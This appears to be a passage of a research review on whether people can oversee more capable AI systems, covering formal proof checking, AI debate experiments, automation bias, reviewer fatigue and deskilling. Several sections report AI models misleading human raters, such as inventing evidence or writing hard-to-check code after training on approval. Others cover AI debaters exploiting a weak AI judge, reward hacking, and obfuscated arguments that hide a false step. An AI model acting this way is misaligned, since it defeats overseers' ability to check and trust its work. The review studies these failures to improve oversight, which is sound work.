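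They had to follow the proof instead, and not all nine could assess it in detail. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant part of number theory, and he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, who also tried to judge what the result meant for the field, wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment. Victor Wang thought checking had gone smoothly partly because the argument fits into a few pages. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof.

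People might have found the disproof themselves, which makes it weaker evidence that they can check work beyond their own ability. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one a month earlier. However, Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct one and failed. Wood also warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

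The third result is about how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The ordinary method needs about n³, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the result. The first half, from October, is a method that achieves 9/4. Several researchers re-proved it, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out one such algorithm.

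The other half is the claim that no method can do better, so there is no example to try out. The argument runs to 111 pages and depends on other new manuscripts. OpenAI therefore also wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a formal language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from 257,771 lines of code and ran it through two separate checking programs. Both accepted it using only Lean's standard axioms.

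### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal checking removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which matters because machines increasingly write proofs. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean proofs. Formal checking also catches the kind of error that people miss. Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that it had not formalised, after someone found a sign error.

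Lean cannot verify that the theorem it has checked is the one people care about. Someone has to compare the formal statement with what the mathematicians meant. For matrix multiplication this is manageable, since the file with the statement is short. A reader has to confirm, among other things, that the statement counts each operation as one unit and requires the exact product.

Maier compared the statement with the manuscript and found two differences. The Lean version leaves out methods that use division, which the manuscript covers, and Lean has not checked the manuscript's exact lower limit for each size of matrix. Leaving out division makes little difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. But a reader needs to know the subject to notice the omission and recognize that it is harmless.

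A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Go Check Yourself derived a related theorem that any circuit that tests a list for repeated entries must exceed a certain size. If the definitions had accidentally ruled out every such circuit, the theorem would have been true but worthless. The auditors therefore constructed a working circuit in Lean for every word length from 1 up.

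Many formal proofs also assume earlier results without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof that assumes two older theorems. The researchers compared the wording of both theorems with the original publications by hand.

The same limit applies outside mathematics. The engineer in the earlier example could demand a formal proof that the agent's patch closes the login flaw. Even if the proof were valid, the patch could still accept expired sessions if nobody had included session expiry in the requirement. Formal checking would save her from reading the code line by line, but she would still have to work out everything the patch must not change, which may take just as much knowledge of the system.

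### Where checking breaks down

Debate relies on an opponent who can find the mistake, which may be impossible in a long enough argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest system can split a claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, so that neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the error is. Similarly, a quick test can establish that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors.

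The paper's remedy is to let the second system estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so that it no longer has to name the false one. The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is. If these assumptions fail, a judge can reject any argument whose steps she cannot check, but she will then reject some correct arguments too.

Other tasks have no steps that a person could check separately. A social worker deciding whether a child can safely return home weighs a parent's recovery, the child's wishes, a neighbour's report and much else, and none of these settles the matter alone. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. They were unsure that this would work when the considerations can't simply be added together, or when people can't say how they weigh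 them. An experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. Verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own theorems exclude claims that are neither definitely true nor definitely false.

Checking also fails when the evidence does not exist yet. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. An AI system might recommend a way of teaching six-year-olds to read, claiming it will raise their earnings at 30. An education official can check the system's sources and arithmetic, and a rival system can point out weak assumptions, but neither can find out today what those children will earn in 24 years.

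She can ask for something she can measure sooner, such as reading scores after a year. She can check those scores directly, but they are only indirect evidence about earnings. If developers then train the system on the scores, it may learn to raise them in ways that don't improve the children's later lives, much as the office robot could satisfy its trainers by hiding the mess.

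## How accurately do people judge AI answers beyond their own knowledge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. In one of them, 41.3% of the judges picked the true statement from a pair about a scientific subject before they read any arguments, and 57.6% did after reading a debate between two AI systems about the pair.

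The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, before choosing and rating their confidence again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

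In the comparison procedure, called consultancy, a single AI system argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it. Accuracy among the 80 judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%. About as many judges switched to the true statement (16) as switched away from it (18). In the debate experiment, 19 of 92 judges switched to the true statement and only 4 switched away from it.

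The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and most of the judges who changed their minds switched to the correct answer. But 35 of the 54 judges who started out wrong stayed wrong. With so few judges, the final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 67%, so it is not clear that they ended up doing better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit transfers to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the two figures come from different questions, and the second was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Final scores in the two debate experiments were nearly equal, which Carro and colleagues interpret as a sign that the benefit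 transfers. This is very weak evidence, because the uncertainty on the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging, but their judges had advantages that an overseer may not have. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people who could question an unreliable chat model scored higher than both the model alone and people working unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which works only while people know things the model does not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when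 the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger AI debaters helped weaker judges in the same setup. According to Carro and colleagues, later work found no consistent benefit from debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In each session they could question either two debaters or a single consultant, all copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

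| Accuracy before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single advocate. The margin was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller margin could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the margins differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate. A good part of debate's lead therefore reflects the harm a single advocate can do. Most of the evidence for debate in this experiment concerns people who hear both sides from systems that have done the reading for them.

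### Checking a system that is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a harsh test, because real systems are right much more often and the people who check them know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore told 192 participants that the model they would question was correct most of the time, but not always. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right for three of the four.

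Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its direct answer. They caught some of its errors but rejected more correct answers than incorrect ones. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found a similar pattern when the AI outperformed people.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable improvement, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this advantage in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it is the kind of help an overseer wants if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

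They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so some of what looks like successful oversight was luck.

In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who expects the system to be right can easily find a page that seems to support its answer.

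### Training against the rater

The debaters and consultants in these experiments had not been trained on their judges' verdicts. Training on human feedback does reward a model for winning approval, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the people who check the results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports on small language models trained on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators approved the models' work more often after training, by 14.3 percentage points in programming, although the work was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted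 rose by 18.3 points in programming and, in one version of the training, from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task.

The trained models had become harder to check. On the reading task, they selected or invented supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. This is unsurprising, since training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

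Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a reader's comment on the forum version of the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

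In their full post, the critics say they do not question the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly ordinary training brings out that incentive remains uncertain, and the figures of 24 and 18 points are not a sound estimate of this.

Most newer experiments use a machine instead of a human rater. Carro and colleagues describe two from 2026. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training through debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

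### Dividing the work

If people and machines make different mistakes, a developer can give each the cases they judge better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers averaged 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence.

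The AI rater assessed every sentence 50 times, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or less, and the AI's verdict was used for the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combined verdicts were 89.3% accurate overall, better than either people or the AI alone.

The gain is small because people saw only 15% of the sentences. The division also gives overseers no protection against the AI rater's confident mistakes. By these figures, the rater made about 236 mistakes, roughly 125 of them in sentences that no person would see.

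Jain and colleagues then tested which kinds of AI assistance improve people's judgements of the uncertain sentences. They compared nine versions of an assistant against no assistant, with an average of 72 people per condition.

- When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did much better on sentences where the verdict was right, reaching 86%, but did worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.
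- A debate between two AI outputs, one for each verdict, made no measurable difference in either case. People may have ignored it.
- Search results with selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's undisclosed verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help.

Only the last version improved accuracy overall. It gave people material to judge and left the conclusion to them. With this help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and the results were compared with the first round.

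The next round makes this more likely. By then, individuals' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. A company that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore give its experienced staff a tool that makes them less accurate.

### A widening gap

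Human experiments are slow, and researchers can more easily vary how far a system outperforms its judge when the judge is also an AI. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming or logic problems, and a second copy of it acted as critic and indicated whether it agreed. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

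Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge tests its objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish that these conditions apply generally.

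Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If the same is true for people, a human overseer could get most of the benefit of debate from a single independent critique, which takes less time to read than a full debate.

The debates that Carro and colleagues had shown to people did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to start with a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then became slightly less accurate after debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. These tests are hard to compare with the human ones, because a model may keep a false belief simply because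 it was told to.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success changes with the gap in ability between it and a stronger system. It used four contests: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for deliberately hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. The gap was measured in Elo points, the scale used in chess to predict who will win. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate gave the overseer the best chance at any given gap, but success fell in all four contests as the overseen system grew stronger.

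The human results apply only to a limited extent today because Recchia and colleagues' first study used GPT-3.5 and Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, both far behind the best systems of late 2026. Nobody has shown that the same judges would do as well against a current model, and the trend Engels and colleagues found suggests they would do worse.

### When the experts are wrong

Every accuracy figure above depends on someone knowing the right answer. In the sandwiching design, that person is an expert, but experts now make mistakes that the systems under test do not.

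For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

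Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six widely used sets of physics questions. For three sets drawn from public sources, the reviewers examined 152 cases in which the original scoring had rejected every answer by GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed four of these rejections to mistakes by the model and the other 148 to faulty questions, reference answers or marking. In one case, the marking software rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

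The model's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The scores are not directly comparable because the reviewers kept only 116 of the 202 questions.

Both teams found these errors by rechecking answers that had been marked wrong, so they could not detect mistakes that the model and the answer key shared. The answer keys in the experiments on human judges may also contain errors. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves without having experts verify them, and Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from careful human raters. When those raters were mistaken, a correct answer from the AI was marked wrong, and any worker who made the same mistake as the raters was marked right.

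The physicists' experience is also encouraging for oversight. Once they knew from a disagreement where to look, they could find errors in their own work and recognise that a machine had done better.

### Knowledge, persuasion and confidence

Taken together, the results distinguish three things that judges need: knowledge of the subject, resistance to persuasion, and confidence that matches their accuracy. No experiment varied these capacities one at a time.

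General ability does not make up for missing subject knowledge. Recchia and colleagues tested participants' numeracy and reasoning. Numeracy correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they judged the model's answers correctly, and scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed no detectable relationship. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus also made no difference. Neither general ability nor extra effort enabled them to judge a point of contract law. The physicists knew their fields, so they could settle a disagreement once they had noticed it.

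People can also be persuaded to give up correct answers. In the consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, judges who started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one kept their answer only 49.3% of the time. Judges who started with the wrong answer and faced a consultant arguing for the right one switched 74.7% of the time. If judges had been harder to persuade, they would have kept more of their correct answers but also more of their wrong ones. They needed to tell good arguments from bad ones, and hearing an opponent helped somewhat. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

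A judge has calibrated confidence if she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, in which they heard only one side, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

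Argument and discussion can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In the consultancy experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell. In another experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but accuracy stayed at about 62%. Voting without discussion looked more promising. When the researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

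People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of individual judgements were right after the debate, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. An overseer who acted only when she was this sure would still be wrong a quarter of the time, and would have to leave nearly three-quarters of cases to someone else.

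## Do attention and skill survive long periods of supervising AI?

In most experiments on human judges, people answer a limited number of questions and have good reason to expect mistakes. An overseer at work may check hundreds of outputs a day, nearly all of them sound, for years. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, and their results on attention are mostly discouraging. The evidence that supervising machines also reduces skill is newer and more mixed.

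### Automation bias

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

In a classic experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a flight simulation, some with an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. The researchers said the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

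Professionals make the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

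| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this drop may reflect the loss of useful help, since the comparison is with cases where the suggestion was right, not with unaided work. Even so, the most experienced group, though less dependent on the machine than the less experienced groups, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

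### Long watches and rare faults

Norman Mackworth began his work on attention because British radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. In experiments published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. They had to press a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about a quarter in the second, and a similar share for the rest of the two-hour watch.

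People can learn to be careless when they supervise a reliable machine. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but more than 80% when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the system also did well, so the poor detection came from combining constant reliability with other work.

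People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Reading a patch is more absorbing than watching a pointer, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to how long an engineer can concentrate on a review. The two later results are more relevant, because she has other work to do and, if the agent is good, rarely sees a fault.

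### Fewer false alarms, more missed faults

A reviewer can miss a fault because she can't tell good outputs from bad ones, or because she wants strong evidence before she flags anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. She catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. That gives 8 catches and about 50 false alarms, so about one flag in seven is justified. The colleagues who follow up her flags will probably complain, and her manager may tell her to raise fewer.

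She can do that without getting any better at the job. The theory assumes that every output strikes her as more or less suspicious, and that she flags those above some threshold. Her impressions of good outputs form a bell curve, and her impressions of bad ones form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′:

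d′ = z(share of bad outputs flagged) − z(share of good outputs flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ = 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.487. If she raises her threshold until she flags only 1% of good outputs, the second term becomes −2.326. The first term must then be 2.487 − 2.326 = 0.161, which means she catches 56% of the bad outputs.

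| Reviewer | Bad outputs caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, d′ = 2.487 | 8.0 | 50 |
| Stricter threshold, d′ = 2.487 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Tired, d′ = 2.0, still flags 5% of good outputs | 6.4 | 50 |

The last two reviewers miss similar numbers of faults for different reasons. The strict one could catch more by lowering her threshold for reporting a fault, but the tired one could do so only by raising even more false alarms, unless she recovers her ability to tell good outputs from bad. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed the misses in rare-target searches largely to a change of threshold. Seeing few targets makes people less willing to report one, even when nobody has told them to be strict.

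Whether the stricter threshold is a mistake depends on what a missed fault costs. With 99 good outputs for every bad one, the reviewer minimises total cost if she flags an output whenever

(chance of this impression from a bad output) / (chance of it from a good one) > 99 × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Her original threshold is right if a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stricter one is right if a miss is only about seven times as bad. A manager who demands fewer false alarms is therefore judging how bad a missed fault is, perhaps without realising it.

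The same arithmetic applies when software raises the flags and a person has to respond. *Deciding with the machine* describes a hypothetical hospital nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After dozens of false alarms over several weeks, she dismisses the alerts by reflex. Health workers call this alert fatigue, and it can make a warning system useless even if the system flags every real case.

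### An assistant that gradually fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when a reliable assistant starts to fail. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI assistant had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

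Half the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half had to record their own classification first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer.

Average accuracy with the assistant fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. While the assistant was good, participants did worse than it did because they overrode some of its correct recommendations. Once it deteriorated, their answers were more accurate than the assistant's but less accurate than the ones the forcing group gave before seeing its recommendations. The forcing group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the session, so these participants were changing correct answers to wrong ones.

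Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the assistant had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Cognitive forcing did not help overall. In the last block, participants who had committed to an answer first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the others. This is surprising, because they had better evidence of the failure. If their errors are independent, a physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a 90%-accurate assistant on about a quarter of recordings, and with one that is always wrong on 80% of them. Someone who had just written down her own answers could have noticed the disagreements accumulating.

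Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves when they disagreed with the assistant. In the forcing group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell although those answers had not become less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the assistant did. They may have inferred from the advertised 96% that a disagreement was probably their own mistake, which would have been reasonable in the first block.

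The study is limited because the decline was steep and came in the same order for everyone, the participants had no patient to examine, and the last block combined two malfunctions. The session was also short, so it tested whether people notice a change, not whether their attention lasts. But a hospital would normally have less evidence of a decline than these participants did, since a real assistant is more likely to lose a few points of accuracy over several months than to become wrong every time.

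### Approving the work of software agents

Software developers now supervise AI this way more than almost anyone else. Coding agents ask for permission as they work, and people who have to grant it repeatedly stop looking closely at what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that the person approving an agent's actions is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and their own goal.

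Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they manage this. Most were highly experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They put considerable effort into preparation, such as restricting what an agent could delete, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with the help of four shortcuts:

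- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the work was in a field they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

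Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Some developers were much stricter, including one who said he read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. A reviewer using all four shortcuts could still approve the security patch that lets expired login sessions through. Someone who doesn't know the session system would read in the plan that the patch closes the flaw, see tests for the fix and a summary of it, and have no reason to look further.

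The amount of material has grown since those interviews. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, agents working interactively with the company's employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing and by monitoring the agents' progress, which the researchers call "meta-work". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

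In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein relates the study to older research on automation, which found that new machines change people's work rather than simply reducing it. He notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. If a company treats the agents' waiting time as waste, it will see careful human review as a delay.

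Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and counted how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a proposed change. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was typically 8 points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for it. Among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

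### What reverted changes can show

If tired or absent reviewers were letting bad code through, a company might expect to undo more of it later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an increase at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers over 28 months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 before the order, but the share of changes that reverted an earlier one had fallen slightly.

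He and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for an increase of 1.5 to 2.1 times, since some of the growth occurred across all developers at once and may have had other causes. They also found little sign of padding, as the typical change became larger and the share of very small changes fell.

Human review became much thinner over the same period:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
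| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer left comments in about as many reviews as before and gave twice as many approvals without comment. AI-written changes received slightly more comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get through review.

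The flat revert rate is evidence against the most pessimistic view. If the new code had often broken things that customers or colleagues noticed quickly, developers would have reverted more of it. It may also mean that human reviewers had never caught many faults of this kind, or that the automated reviewers caught them just as well. In either case, the company lost less protection than the fall in human review would lead one to expect.

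But someone reverts a change only after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it rather than repair it. Nobody would revert the faulty security patch until they discovered that old sessions still worked, and even then an engineer might well fix it with a new patch. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for changes overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain.

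Reverts also don't measure how much of the system the developers still understand. Engineers learn how a system fits together partly by reviewing colleagues' work, and they may learn very little from approving a change without comment.

### Does supervising a machine wear away skill?

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to supervise it. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still leave operators to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing, and operators have little chance to develop either when the machine works well. They also need more skill than before, because they step in when something unusual has happened.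 Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Bainbridge also anticipated the problem of overseeing a more capable system, a task she called impossible. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

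Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and summarise it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They also describe a loop that could make the problem worse, though nobody has measured it in full. An overseer who has lost skill or attention approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer even less reason to think. Training on human feedback already has this incentive problem, but in this loop the raters also get worse as training goes on.

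Much of the evidence cited in their position paper concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people assigned to supervise it. Using and supervising AI overlap when the AI is an agent, but an auditor who tests a system's outputs every day may be practising the skills she needs. The strongest evidence for lost skill comes from people who delegated work they used to do themselves.

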